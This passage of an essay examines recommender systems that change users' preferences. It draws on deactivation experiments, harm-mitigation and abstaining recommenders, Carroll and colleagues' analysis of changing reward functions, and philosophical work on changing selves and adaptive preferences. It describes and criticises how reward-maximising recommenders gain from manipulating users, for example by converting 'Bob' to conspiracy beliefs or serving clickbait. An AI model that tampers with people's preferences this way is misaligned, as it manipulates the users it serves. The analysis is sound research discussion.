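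An effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations more on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041 standard deviations.

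In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, people paid to cut their use reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher, mostly because they could concentrate better and felt less distracted. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were statistically indistinguishable from zero. All these experiments changed whether or how long people used a platform. Gauthier and colleagues instead changed only the feed on X, and detected no change in well-being.

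The 2018 result is good evidence that the price people put on a service can be a poor guide to how it makes them feel, but it is weaker evidence that Facebook made participants worse off overall. Participants knew less about the news after four weeks away, and someone may reasonably keep a service that makes them slightly less cheerful if it keeps them informed or in touch with family abroad.

Reported well-being also leaves out harm that people don't feel. The person who gradually lost all interest in local news doesn't miss it, so their answers to a survey about their mood would show nothing wrong. Those answers also wouldn't reflect the harm to other people, such as neighbours who now have one fewer person at a council meeting.

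People may also adapt their standards. Suppose someone rates their evenings 7 out of 10 both before and after a year of watching short clips. Their evenings may be as good as before, or they may have forgotten what an absorbing evening was like and now give a 7 to one they would once have given a 5. Adaptation can hide benefits too. A man who reported an 8 as a heavy metal fan and later an 8 as a fado lover may have found something much better and raised his standards to match.

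Researchers could check for changing standards by asking people to rate the same imaginary evening on both dates. If someone's rating rises from 5 to 7, they may be using the scale differently, or they may have come to like that kind of evening more. The experiments so far are too short to settle this. Six weeks may be long enough for people to feel relief at leaving a platform, but a taste that took a year to form may take longer to fade.

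### Putting the harm in the content

Some researchers avoid the problem of judging preferences by deciding in advance which items are harmful. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, study a recommender that never shows a harmful item. At each step, the user either clicks on one of its suggestions or ignores them and picks something elsewhere, where harmful items are available. The chance of harm is

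P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × h,

where h is the share of harmful items among the user's choices elsewhere.

If tastes are fixed, h is fixed too, and the only way to reduce harm is to get more clicks. With h at 20%, raising the chance of a click from 70% to 80% lowers the chance of harm from 6% to 4%. Chee and colleagues proved that the best policy is then to show the items with the highest predicted chance of a click, however much weight the designer puts on avoiding harm. No other ranking would reduce the harm that remains.

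The result fails when tastes move towards whatever the user has just chosen. Suppose a violent but permitted film has an 80% chance of a click, and repeatedly watching such films raises h to 40%. The chance of harm is then 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. With a gentler film that has a 75% chance of a click and leaves h at 20%, the chance of harm is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%, but ranking by clicks still picks the violent film.

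A designer might try to fix this by ranking for the user's present tastes, working out where those tastes will settle, and then ranking again. Chee and colleagues proved that this can fall arbitrarily far short of the best policy when avoiding harm is given enough weight, because each round of ranking still treats tastes as fixed. Their method accounts for long-run tastes from the start.

They tested their method on simulated users whose starting tastes came from real film ratings. For action films, it had an 81.0% chance of a click and a 5.5% chance of harm, compared with 77.8% and 7.1% for ranking by the users' original tastes. It did better on both measures in all five genres they tested. Their model relied on an assumption about how the users' tastes changed.

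An advantage of this approach over measuring how far people's tastes have moved is that a move from heavy metal to fado doesn't count as harm, because neither is on the list of harmful items. But the results depend on the list. In the simulation, a film counted as harmful if a parental guide rated it "Severe" for violence, sex, profanity, drug use or frightening scenes. That rating may be a sensible warning for a ten-year-old, but it is a poor measure of harm to adults. The approach would also record no harm if someone spent five hours a night on videos that aren't on the list and stopped seeing friends.

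The improved recommender also reduces harm by steering people's tastes. It chooses some films because of the preferences they will produce, and would choose differently if preferences could not change. This counts as user tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. Many people would welcome this steering if it kept them away from something dangerous, but they might object if the company had drawn up the list to suit its advertisers.

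### A recommender that may abstain

The system could also make no suggestion when one is unlikely to help. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated 250 travellers choosing where to go after work in an invented city. A trip's value was the traveller's enjoyment minus the cost of getting there. A recommendation harmed a traveller if it left them worse off than the trip they would have chosen themselves. The researchers could check this by rerunning the simulation without a recommender.

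They tested two filters. One allowed a suggestion only if the trip was likely enough to be worth more than it cost. The other allowed a suggestion only if the expected regret, meaning the shortfall from the best trip available, was small enough. If no suggestion passed, the travellers chose for themselves.

| | Average trip value | Harmed | Helped | Suggestions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | – | – | 100% |
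| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 39.7% | 43.8% | 33% |
| Filter on chance of a worthwhile trip (at least 60%) | 0.231 | 32.2% | 51.0% | 62% |
| Filter on expected regret | 0.242 | 31.3% | 51.8% | 45% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 27.8% | 53.4% | 41% |

The standard recommender raised the average value of a trip while harming almost as many people as it helped. Both filters did much better. Uğurel and Yabe say that filtering closed about two-thirds of the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge of travellers' tastes, but by their own averages it closed about half. Tightening the filters eventually made results worse, because they withheld good suggestions as well as bad ones. Even the recommender with perfect knowledge left more than a quarter of travellers worse off, partly because it ignored traffic.

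A company could not rerun a real evening to see what its users would have done, so it would have to estimate their enjoyment from feedback, which has the same problems as clicks and ratings. This kind of filter also needs a fixed measure of what each person likes. Suppose Ines's app could suggest a race two hours away, and the journey has a value of -0.5 on the scale of her tastes. In March she would value the race at 0.2, so the trip would leave her 0.3 worse off and the app should not suggest it. In June she would value the race at 0.8, so the trip would leave her 0.3 better off. If the app's running videos caused the difference, the app would pass the test because it had changed her tastes.

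## Should the earlier or the later preferences judge the change?

The two-hour journey to a race is worth making by Ines's June preferences but not by her March ones. To judge whether the app did her good, we have to pick one set of preferences or combine the two. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what follows from eight possible answers. Philosophers have argued over the same problem for decades, mostly about choices people make for themselves, such as whether to marry. Economists faced it when they tried to decide whether advertising makes buyers better off.

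### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Engineers often model a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. Engineers design the system to collect as much reward as possible. Because the reward function never changes, a recommender designed this way treats its user's tastes as fixed.

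Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. At each step the person has a "cognitive state" θ, and

R_θ(s, a, s′)

is the score someone in that state would give to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. The system's action can affect the next θ as well as the next state of the world. Any θ can score any step, including steps at which the person will be in a different state. Someone can therefore score today what will happen to them next year, even if they will see it differently by then.

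A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn reward functions from people's feedback can't cleanly separate the three. A change in the reward function can therefore reflect a change in beliefs or moods, not only in preferences.

In the paper's main example, an app can show a man called Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Bob initially scores the videos −100 and being left alone +10. If he sees the videos, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who scores them +100 and being left alone −100. One step without videos returns him to his original outlook.

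Suppose the app shows Bob the videos at every step. He still has his original outlook during the first step, so he scores it −100. After that he is a convert and scores every step +100.

| Steps | Total if the app always shows the videos | Total if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

If the aim is to maximise the satisfaction Bob feels at the time, converting him is the better plan over three or more steps. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks make much the same calculation, because each click reflects what the user wanted at that moment.

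The totals are very different if a single outlook is used to score all three steps. Under Bob's original outlook, the videos score −300 and leaving him alone scores 30. Under the convert's outlook, the videos score 300 and leaving him alone scores −300. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, which means that no policy (a rule for what the system does in each situation) gets the highest expected total under every reward function the person could come to have.

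Most people would probably side with the original Bob. One good reason is that the videos changed his beliefs, and his new preferences count for little if they depend on falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues accept that a designer might want to score every step as a person with correct beliefs would.

They also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has exercised, she scores nudges +100 and being left alone −100, even for times when she is tired again. Many people would side with the energised Diana, but her numbers are the same as Bob's, so any formula that uses only these numbers gives the same result for both. To treat them differently, a designer has to consider something else, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true or how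 valuable Diana's health is.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might give the system. The table uses Bob and Diana as examples, along with Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

| Objective | What the system aims for | Appeal | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The highest total, scoring each step by the person's preferences at that step | The person living through each moment judges it | It turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
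| Final | The highest total by the preferences the person ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | It converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial | The highest total by the preferences the person starts with | Changing someone's mind earns no reward in itself | It makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural-shift | The highest total, scoring each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system | People can still change their minds | It also makes Derek a miserable poet |
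| Constrained | The highest real-time total that leaves preferences to develop as they would without the system | It rules out influence | It could stop a tutor or therapist from helping |
| Myopic | The highest score for the next step, by present preferences | Changes that pay off later earn nothing | It serves clickbait |
| Privileged | The highest total by one set of preferences chosen as correct | It works well if the choice is right | Someone has to make the choice |
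| Unambiguously desirable | A policy that none of the person's possible preferences ranks below inaction | No version of the person loses | It leaves Diana on the sofa |

The final objective favours conversion even more than the real-time one, because it ignores Bob's original outlook. After a single step of videos, the converted Bob scores that step 100 in retrospect. He would have scored the step 10 if the app had left him alone. A platform that trained its recommender on users' ratings of their year, collected each December, would have a similar incentive to turn users into people who give high ratings.

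Scoring by the initial preferences protects Bob from conversion if he starts with his original outlook. But if he starts as a convert, the best policy is to keep showing him the videos and to convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot that has learned a patient's preferences at the first session. If the patient approved of his unhealthy habits of thought then, the chatbot might encourage them, even if he would soon have come to question them.

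Derek's case shows that scoring by the initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. Derek wants to be a poet whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant that maximises the total score according to this ambition will persuade him to become a poet and remain one, although he will then score every step −10. The natural-shift objective leads to the same advice, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Choosing his ambition as the privileged set of preferences doesn't help either. Some philosophers would privilege the preferences of an ideal observer, who knows everything relevant and is calm and impartial, but nobody can reach that state and report what they prefer.

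The real-time objective has another flaw, which may be more serious than its effect on Bob. It can favor an action that the person would reject both before and after the change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person initially scores inaction 5 and a certain influence 0, then scores them 25 and 20 after being influenced. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both cases. Over three steps, inaction totals 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 under the real-time objective, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second total is higher only because the influenced person gives both options higher scores.

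A defender of the real-time objective could reply that Bob's numbers are wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad, he should score the first step at −1,000, or whatever it takes to outweigh all the later enjoyment. But the later Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the original Bob could lower his again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this could go on indefinitely. Adding scores across time only makes sense if a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which their answers don't guarantee.

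### How far ahead the system looks

The number of steps over which a system adds up its rewards is called its horizon. Bob's app starts to gain from converting him at a horizon of three. Compared with leaving him alone, the conversion costs 110 points in the first step and gains 90 in every later one, so it pays when

90(H − 1) > 110,

where H is the horizon. A much smaller gain would only delay this. If the convert scored the videos 11 instead of 100, he would be just one point per step better off than the original Bob, and conversion would still pay from step 112.

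Carroll and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for the real-time objective, in finite, deterministic cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average score per step after the change would be higher than the best possible average without it, every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. The gain eventually outweighs any loss from making the change, because the loss comes only at the beginning and the gain continues. The theorem doesn't establish that any real recommender has found such a change, or that users can't recover from one.

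Short horizons are safer in one respect, because a system can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps if its training covers only five. But clickbait works in a single step. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a misleading headline earns 10 points and an honest one earns 6, but after one misleading headline the user trusts the app less and scores everything 1.

| Horizon | Clickbait first | Honest headlines throughout |
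|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 |

A myopic system picks clickbait, which a system that looks two steps ahead avoids. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Even a long-horizon system has a reason to use clickbait at the last step of a session if its training ignores what comes afterwards.

Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could reward another kind of influence, such as building a compulsive habit over several weeks. To choose a horizon that avoids the worst kinds of influence, a designer would have to know which kinds are possible on a platform and how long each takes to produce a reward. There may be no such horizon if clickbait is rewarded only at horizons below ten steps and habit-building is rewarded at horizons above five.

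A system's horizon can also be longer than it looks. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how much watching it would lead to in the rest of the session. The choice is myopic because the system picks one video at a time, but the prediction depends on which videos the system will choose next. If engineers repeatedly record the resulting sessions, retrain the predictions on them and release the new version, each version's predictions include the effects of the previous version's later choices. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process ends up with the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. They doubt that real platforms meet the conditions exactly, because good predictions are hard to get and the platforms keep changing.

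### Old ambitions and unwanted marriages

Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek from an example in Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's version, a man wanted above all to be a poet when he was young, even if he later stopped wanting to. He has since lost the desire. Parfit asked whether the old desire gives him any reason to write poems now.

Most people think past desires don't count. This is a problem for those who argue that we should consider our future desires today because we should care equally about all parts of our lives. If the date of a desire makes no difference, past desires should count too. Parfit also described a rival view, the present-aim theory, on which it is rational for people to act on the aims they have now. On this view, Ines has no reason in March to welcome a change that would fill her weekends with races, and no reason in June to regret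 it. Each answer is reasonable when she gives it, but a company deciding in March what to show her still doesn't know which to follow.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, discusses a harder case, in which you are thinking of getting married and know that you will prefer to be single if you marry, and married if you stay single. Following your later preferences doesn't help, because whichever you choose, you will wish you had chosen the other.

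Bykvist proposes judging each life by how you would feel about it while living it, and ignoring how you would feel about it if you had chosen the other one. Suppose that as a married person you would give marriage 4 out of 10 and single life 6, while as a single person you would give single life 7 and marriage 9. On this view, only the 4 you would give marriage while married and the 7 you would give single life while single count, so you should stay single. You would envy your married friends because you would rate marriage at 9, but you would be more content with your own life than if you had married.

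Bykvist's view has an attractive consequence for the fado lover. It judges the change by whether he is more content as a fado lover than he would have been if he had remained a heavy metal fan. As a metal fan he might have found the idea of a year of fado dreary, but that doesn't count against the change, because he doesn't live through that year with a metal fan's tastes.

The same view seems to favour the videos in Bob's case. He would score his life at 100 per step while living it if converted, and at 10 if not. Carroll and colleagues object that Bykvist's approach relies on trusting the judgement of future selves, which is a mistake if the influence that produced them was improper. Bykvist also asks only what it would be prudent for a person to choose, so even if conversion were good for Bob, it wouldn't follow that a company may convert him without asking.

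Bykvist also argues, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, that shifting preferences threaten to make the idea of well-being incoherent. The problem arises if we accept both that our preferences determine what is better for us and that our desires determine what is good for us. Another version of the marriage case shows how these claims can conflict. Suppose that if you marry, you will want the marriage a little but want single life more. If you stay single, you will dislike single life a lot and dislike the idea of marriage slightly less. Marriage would then be good for you if you married, because you would want it, and single life would be bad for you if you stayed single, because you would dislike it. Something good for you should be better for you than something bad for you, so marriage is better. But by the preferences you would have as a married person, single life is better.

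A company that measures success by satisfied preferences could find this contradiction in its own data. Users of feed A might mildly like it but prefer feed B, while users of feed B dislike it and prefer feed A. Satisfaction scores would then favour feed A, but a survey asking feed A's users which feed they would rather have would favour feed B.

### Choosing what you can't imagine

These answers assume that people can tell in advance how their later selves will feel. The philosopher L. A. Paul denied this for some of the most important choices in life. Her target is the standard theory of rational choice, which *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) sets out as follows. The value of an act A is

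V(A) = Σ p(S)U(A, S),

where S is a possible state of the world, p(S) is how probable the person thinks it is, and U(A, S) is how good the outcome would be if they did A in that state. If some act has the highest value, it is irrational to choose one that doesn't.

Paul's best-known example is having a first child. People can't know what being a parent will be like for them until they are parents, so they can't fill in U. The experience may also change what they care about, and then it is unclear whether the formula should use their U from before or after the change. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. She suggests that people can still rationally choose such an experience if they do so to discover what it is like and who they will become.

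Paul's suggestion works for someone who knows they are facing a transformative choice. The heavy metal fan never faced one, so he never decided to find out who he would be as a lover of fado. He played one unfamiliar song twice, made hundreds of other small choices about what to play next, and a year later he was in Lisbon. If anyone could have foreseen this, it was the company, which had seen the same thing happen to other listeners.

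### Giving each self a weight

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, thinks that people can still choose rationally when their values change. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he explains that he came to the problem after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He concluded that he should treat himself as a group of past, present and future selves and decide on behalf of the whole group.

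In a draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) combines the preferences of a person's selves at different times. Each self has a local utility function, which measures how good that self thinks each outcome is. The person decides by a global utility function, a weighted average of the local ones. Pettigrew took this method from the study of groups, where researchers use it to combine experts' judgements, for example on future sea levels.

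For Bob, suppose that the past and present selves have the original outlook and the future self has whichever outlook the decision produces. With weights p for the past, n for the present and f for the future, which add up to 1, the value of showing him the videos is

−100p − 100n + 100f.

If the app leaves him alone, all his selves score the result 10, so the weighted average is 10 whatever the weights are.

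| Weight on past / present / future | Show the videos | Leave him alone | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.3 | −40 | 10 | Leave him alone |
| 0.1 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 0 | 10 | Leave him alone |
| 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 20 | 10 | Show the videos |
| 0 / 0.2 / 0.8 | 60 | 10 | Show the videos |

Conversion scores higher whenever the future self has more than 55% of the weight. Suppose Bob weights every year of his life equally and expects to live to 80. Under this weighting, he should welcome the videos at 30, when 62.5% of his life is ahead, but refuse them at 40, when half is left. The share of his life remaining seems like the wrong reason for him to avoid becoming a conspiracy theorist at 40.

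The threshold also depends on which selves belong to the group. The table counts the convert's preferences only if he comes to exist. If they also counted in the life where he never exists, he would score that life −100. Leaving Bob alone would then be worth 10(p + n) − 100f, and conversion would be the better option with only about 35% of the weight on the future. Bykvist's view would exclude the convert's opinion of a life he never leads.

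The scale of the scores matters as much. If the convert felt ten times as strongly and scored the videos 1,000, a weight of just over 10% on the future would be enough in the first calculation. A recommender that produced fanatics would therefore pass this test more easily than one that produced people with a mild new interest.

Pettigrew knows that his solution depends mostly on how the weights are set. He wrote in his project description for the University of Bristol that the major work of the book would be to survey and assess ways of setting them. A person might reasonably give more weight to selves who are closer in time or more like their present self. Paul was not convinced by Pettigrew's solution. Carroll and colleagues think his framework is a significant step forward, but worry that someone who reconsidered the weights at every decision could end up with an inconsistent plan. They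 also ask whether the original Bob's −100 already includes his opinion of life as a happy conspiracy theorist, in which case the weighted average would count the same consideration twice.

The method may be enough for someone deciding about adoption, because it makes them state how much their future self matters. But a company would have to set the weights for millions of strangers, and it would benefit from giving their future selves a high weight, because its recommender shapes what those selves want.

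### Advertising judged by both sets of tastes

If no set of preferences is clearly the right judge, it would help to find cases where the choice makes no difference. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, claimed to have found a large class of them. They studied advertising that changes what buyers want and concluded that markets produce too much of it, even when judged by the tastes it creates.

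Suppose a coffee company sells 1,000 bags a week and advertises at the most profitable level, where spending a little more would leave its profit about the same. Suppose the extra advertising would let it sell more coffee and charge one cent more per bag. The company would collect an extra $10 on the bags it was already selling, but the buyers would lose that $10, so society would gain nothing from it. The company needs the $10 to break even on the extra advertising. The extra advertising therefore costs $10 more than the additional coffee is worth to society.

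In general, the change in welfare from a small increase in advertising is approximately

ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − QΔP,

where ΔΠ is the change in the company's profit, Q is the amount it was already selling, and ΔP is the rise in price. At the most profitable level of advertising ΔΠ is about zero, so welfare falls by QΔP, which is the $10 in the example.

The old and new tastes lead to the same answer because they differ only in the value of the extra coffee. If the advertising sells two more bags, and the old and new values differ by a few cents a bag, the difference is tiny compared with $10. Dixit and Norman could therefore use either set of tastes, as long as they used the same one to judge the situations before and after the advertising.

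Other economists soon challenged the result. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that it fails when there is more than one consumer. Suppose Ana buys a bag of coffee before the campaign and Ben doesn't, but Ben would value it more than Ana does by their tastes after the campaign. If the campaign moves the bag to Ben, it produces a gain by the new tastes. Dixit and Norman had left out such gains because they assumed that the coffee was already going to the people who would value it most after the advertising.

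Franklin Fisher and John McGowan raised a different objection. The campaign may make the brand prestigious, so that people enjoy every bag more. If each of the 1,000 bags gives five cents' more enjoyment, the gain is $50, which outweighs the $10 loss. To count that gain, an economist has to compare buyers' satisfaction before the campaign, judged by their old tastes, with their satisfaction after it, judged by their new ones. This comparison is the real-time objective applied to coffee, and it has the same weakness. A campaign that led people to rate everything higher would count as a benefit, even if they would have preferred, both before and after, that it had never happened.

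Dixit and Norman's argument also assumes that advertising raises the price. If the price stays the same, QΔP is zero and the argument doesn't show that there is too much advertising. Most recommenders charge their users nothing, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. It might apply indirectly if a platform showed more advertisements per hour as people grew fonder of it. The extra advertisements would act like a higher price, because users would see them during hours they would have spent on the platform anyway. The argument wouldn't apply if the platform made people fonder of its videos without adding to this burden.

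### What agreement costs

A similar idea appears in the debate over nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a worry that Paul and Sunstein raised about this test. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, the person may approve of it afterwards only because their values have changed. Bob the convert would approve of his app for this reason. Pettigrew proposes a stricter test, in which people must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. They make both judgments using their global utilities, which already give some weight to their other selves.

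The last of the eight objectives extends this test to systems that act many times. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total by the reward function θ. Inaction always passes, since it is as good as itself. To avoid settling for inaction when something better is available, Carroll and colleagues add that no other policy that passes may be better by one reward function and at least as good by all the others.

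The paper illustrates the rule with Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system could encourage either career, and Taylor would later be glad to have taken whichever one it encouraged. But every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage either career, although the situation is normatively ambiguous.

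For Bob, only inaction passes, because by his original preferences any amount of conspiracy video is worse than being left alone. That seems right, but Diana's numbers are the same, so her trainer can't nudge her either, even if she would be glad of it by the time she got home. The rule lets any set of preferences the person could reach under some policy veto a policy, even one that would never produce those preferences. A system that could change people in many ways might therefore be allowed to do very little. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

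How strict the rule is depends on what counts as inaction. Suppose the heavy metal fan's old tastes give 0.8 to a metal song and 0.2 to a fado song, and his new tastes give the reverse.

| Average score per song | By his old tastes | By his new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| No music service | 0 | 0 |
| Service that plays only metal | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Service that gradually turns to fado and then plays little else | close to 0.2 | close to 0.8 |

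If inaction means no service, both services pass, because each is better than silence by either set of tastes. Neither service is better than the other by both sets, so the rule can't choose between them, and the company decides whether he becomes a fado lover. If inaction means a service that plays only metal, replacing even one metal song with a fado song lowers the total by his old tastes, so the rule forbids it.

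## Do preferences that the system produced deserve any weight?

If a streaming company decides whether a heavy metal fan becomes a fado lover, it can later cite his delight as proof that it serves him well. This defence looks circular. Written out, the objection runs as follows:

1. What justifies a recommender is that it satisfies its users' preferences.
2. The recommender helped to produce those preferences.
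3. Satisfying wants can't justify a process that produced them.
4. So satisfying its users' preferences doesn't justify the recommender.

The conclusion follows only if "helped to produce" means roughly the same as "produced". A service that supplied a tenth of the push towards fado would be in a different position from one that supplied all of it.

### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

*The Dependence Effect* (Galbraith, 1958) makes the best-known version of this argument, about consumer goods in general. It attacks the idea that rich societies must keep producing more because people's wants remain urgent. Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the man can't help having demons, it makes sense to find him the goods. But if he raised the demons himself, and getting the goods makes them work harder, he might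 wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons".

Galbraith thought that production creates wants passively, because people come to want what their neighbours buy, and actively, through advertising. He concluded only that we can no longer assume people are better off when a society produces more, because the extra production may also have created more wants to satisfy.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961) that people learn nearly all their wants beyond food, shelter and sex from those around them. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and Hayek would not have had his own taste for Jane Austen if she had not written. Schools even try to give children a taste for literature. If wants were unimportant whenever supply created them, all of literature would be unimportant.

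This refutes the claim that a process can never deserve credit for satisfying wants it produced, but it doesn't show that recommenders deserve any. Hayek argued that a producer can influence what people want but not determine it, because each producer competes with many others and people also copy their friends. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers wanted.

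A recommender has more control than an advertiser had in 1961, because it selects what each person sees, records the response and adjusts. Hayek expected the influence of other consumers to offset the pressure from any one producer, but a social media feed also selects which other people a user sees. Still, the effects in the experiments on X and YouTube fell far short of determining what users wanted.

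If the recommender produced only part of a preference, the argument justifies discounting only that part. Ines's liking for running videos is 0.8. If the baseline is her starting preferences, the app produced 0.6 of that liking, and satisfying the other 0.2 could count in the app's favor. If the baseline is a chronological feed, the app produced only 0.1, and satisfying the other 0.7 could count. Critics and defenders of the app could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about the discount because they chose different baselines.

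### Is a new want a gain?

Suppose someone has ten wants, all satisfied, and a recommender gives them five more and satisfies those too. They now have fifteen satisfied wants instead of ten, and still have no unsatisfied ones. Galbraith described production as filling a void it had created, which suggests that he would count unsatisfied wants. Hayek's example of literature supports counting satisfied wants.

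Derek Parfit described a case that makes the first number look wrong. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and you will always have a free supply. The desire will not be pleasant, and it will be painful only if it goes unsatisfied. Your life would contain thousands of extra satisfied desires, but few people would think it had improved.

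A reader of Austen gets more from the novel than relief from wanting to read it, while Parfit's addict gets only relief. The supplier created the want in both cases, so the difference must lie in what people get from satisfying it. Someone who can't sleep without scrolling is closer to the addict, even if their wish to scroll is as strong as a fado lover's wish for music.

However we judge the company's record, its users now have the wants it gave them. If the service removed the fado, the man would lose something he cares about. Even if the circularity argument means the company can't take credit for his contentment, it is no reason to ignore what he wants when choosing his next playlist.

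### Do satisfied preferences justify anything?

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) criticise the idea that recommenders do good by satisfying preferences. They argue that most research describes recommenders as estimating what users prefer and finding good items for them. This description amounts to a moral justification, because it treats satisfied preferences as the measure of how well people's lives go. But the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies instead on old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. Khosrowi and Beck therefore question whether recommenders have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

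Tech Policy Press' *It's time to rethink the assumptions that guide the design of tech* gives the example of YouTube, which counts the time someone spends watching, treats this as the time she wants to spend, and then treats what she wants as what is best for her. Either inference can fail on its own. She may have meant to stop an hour ago, or she may want to keep watching and be worse off for it.

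Uğurel and Yabe make the same assumption in their simulation of travellers, which measures welfare against each traveller's fixed "true preference vector". Khosrowi and Beck's criticism doesn't apply to the whole field, though. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives because they doubted that present preferences were the right standard. Khosrowi and Beck outline a research programme but don't offer a finished replacement.

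One replacement is to treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that people often want things for reasons other than their own good, and that false beliefs can lead them to want what is worse for them. Welfare therefore can't consist in getting what one prefers, but preferences are still evidence of it because people usually know a good deal about what suits them. On this view, a preference that a recommender helped to produce may still reflect what is good for the person, but it is weaker evidence than a preference formed without the recommender's influence.

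### Sour grapes

People can also lose the desire for something because they can't have it. In La Fontaine's fable, a hungry fox finds grapes out of reach and decides that they are too sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable to ask why a society should judge its choices by how well they satisfy people's wants, if the available options shape those wants. The fox dislikes the grapes only because he can't get them, yet by his own preferences, keeping them from him does him no harm. Elster called such preferences adaptive.

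Similarly, the simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' study grew to like whatever they expected their feeds to contain. A real user whose app stopped showing long documentaries might decide that documentaries are boring.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised the problem in much more serious cases. Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time learn to want only what seems attainable and to take pleasure in small comforts. A measure based on satisfied desires therefore understates their deprivation. Nussbaum applied the point to women who have grown up believing that it is normal for women to have too little food and schooling.

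The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended many adaptive preferences as rational and worth pursuing. Someone who wanted to be a concert pianist, lacked the talent and came to love teaching the piano seems to have acted sensibly. Bruckner's test is the person's own appraisal of the preference, which is less helpful if the recommender has shaped the appraisal too. He also notes that in the usual telling of the fable, the fox comes to believe falsely that the grapes are sour. In another reading, his taste changes, so that grapes he would once have liked are now too sour for him. Someone could correct the false belief by handing him a grape, but that might not restore his old taste.

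In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Barnes (2009) objects to using the idea of adaptive preference against disabled people who are content with their lives. If a woman says she is happy using a wheelchair and wouldn't want to change, an onlooker who assumes that disability is bad can dismiss her view as an adaptation. Other critics have complained that Western feminists too readily treat women in poor countries as dupes. Someone who finds celebrity gossip tedious could make the same mistake about its fans by taking their contentment as proof that an app has thoroughly changed them.

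These disputes are easier to follow if we separate whether a preference is good evidence of a person's welfare from whether others should respect it. We may doubt, as Sen does, that a person's satisfaction shows how well off they are and still think they have the right to decide how to live, so that doubt alone does not justify overriding their preferences.

### Opera and outrage

If some preferences that a system produced deserve less weight than others, how they arose might explain why. Suppose a music app plays an aria to a woman who likes film scores, and a year later she listens to opera most evenings. A video app shows a clip of an angry council meeting to a man who likes local news, and a year later he spends his evenings watching people shout at officials. Their tastes have changed by the same amount, both are glad of the change, and both apps were trying to increase engagement.

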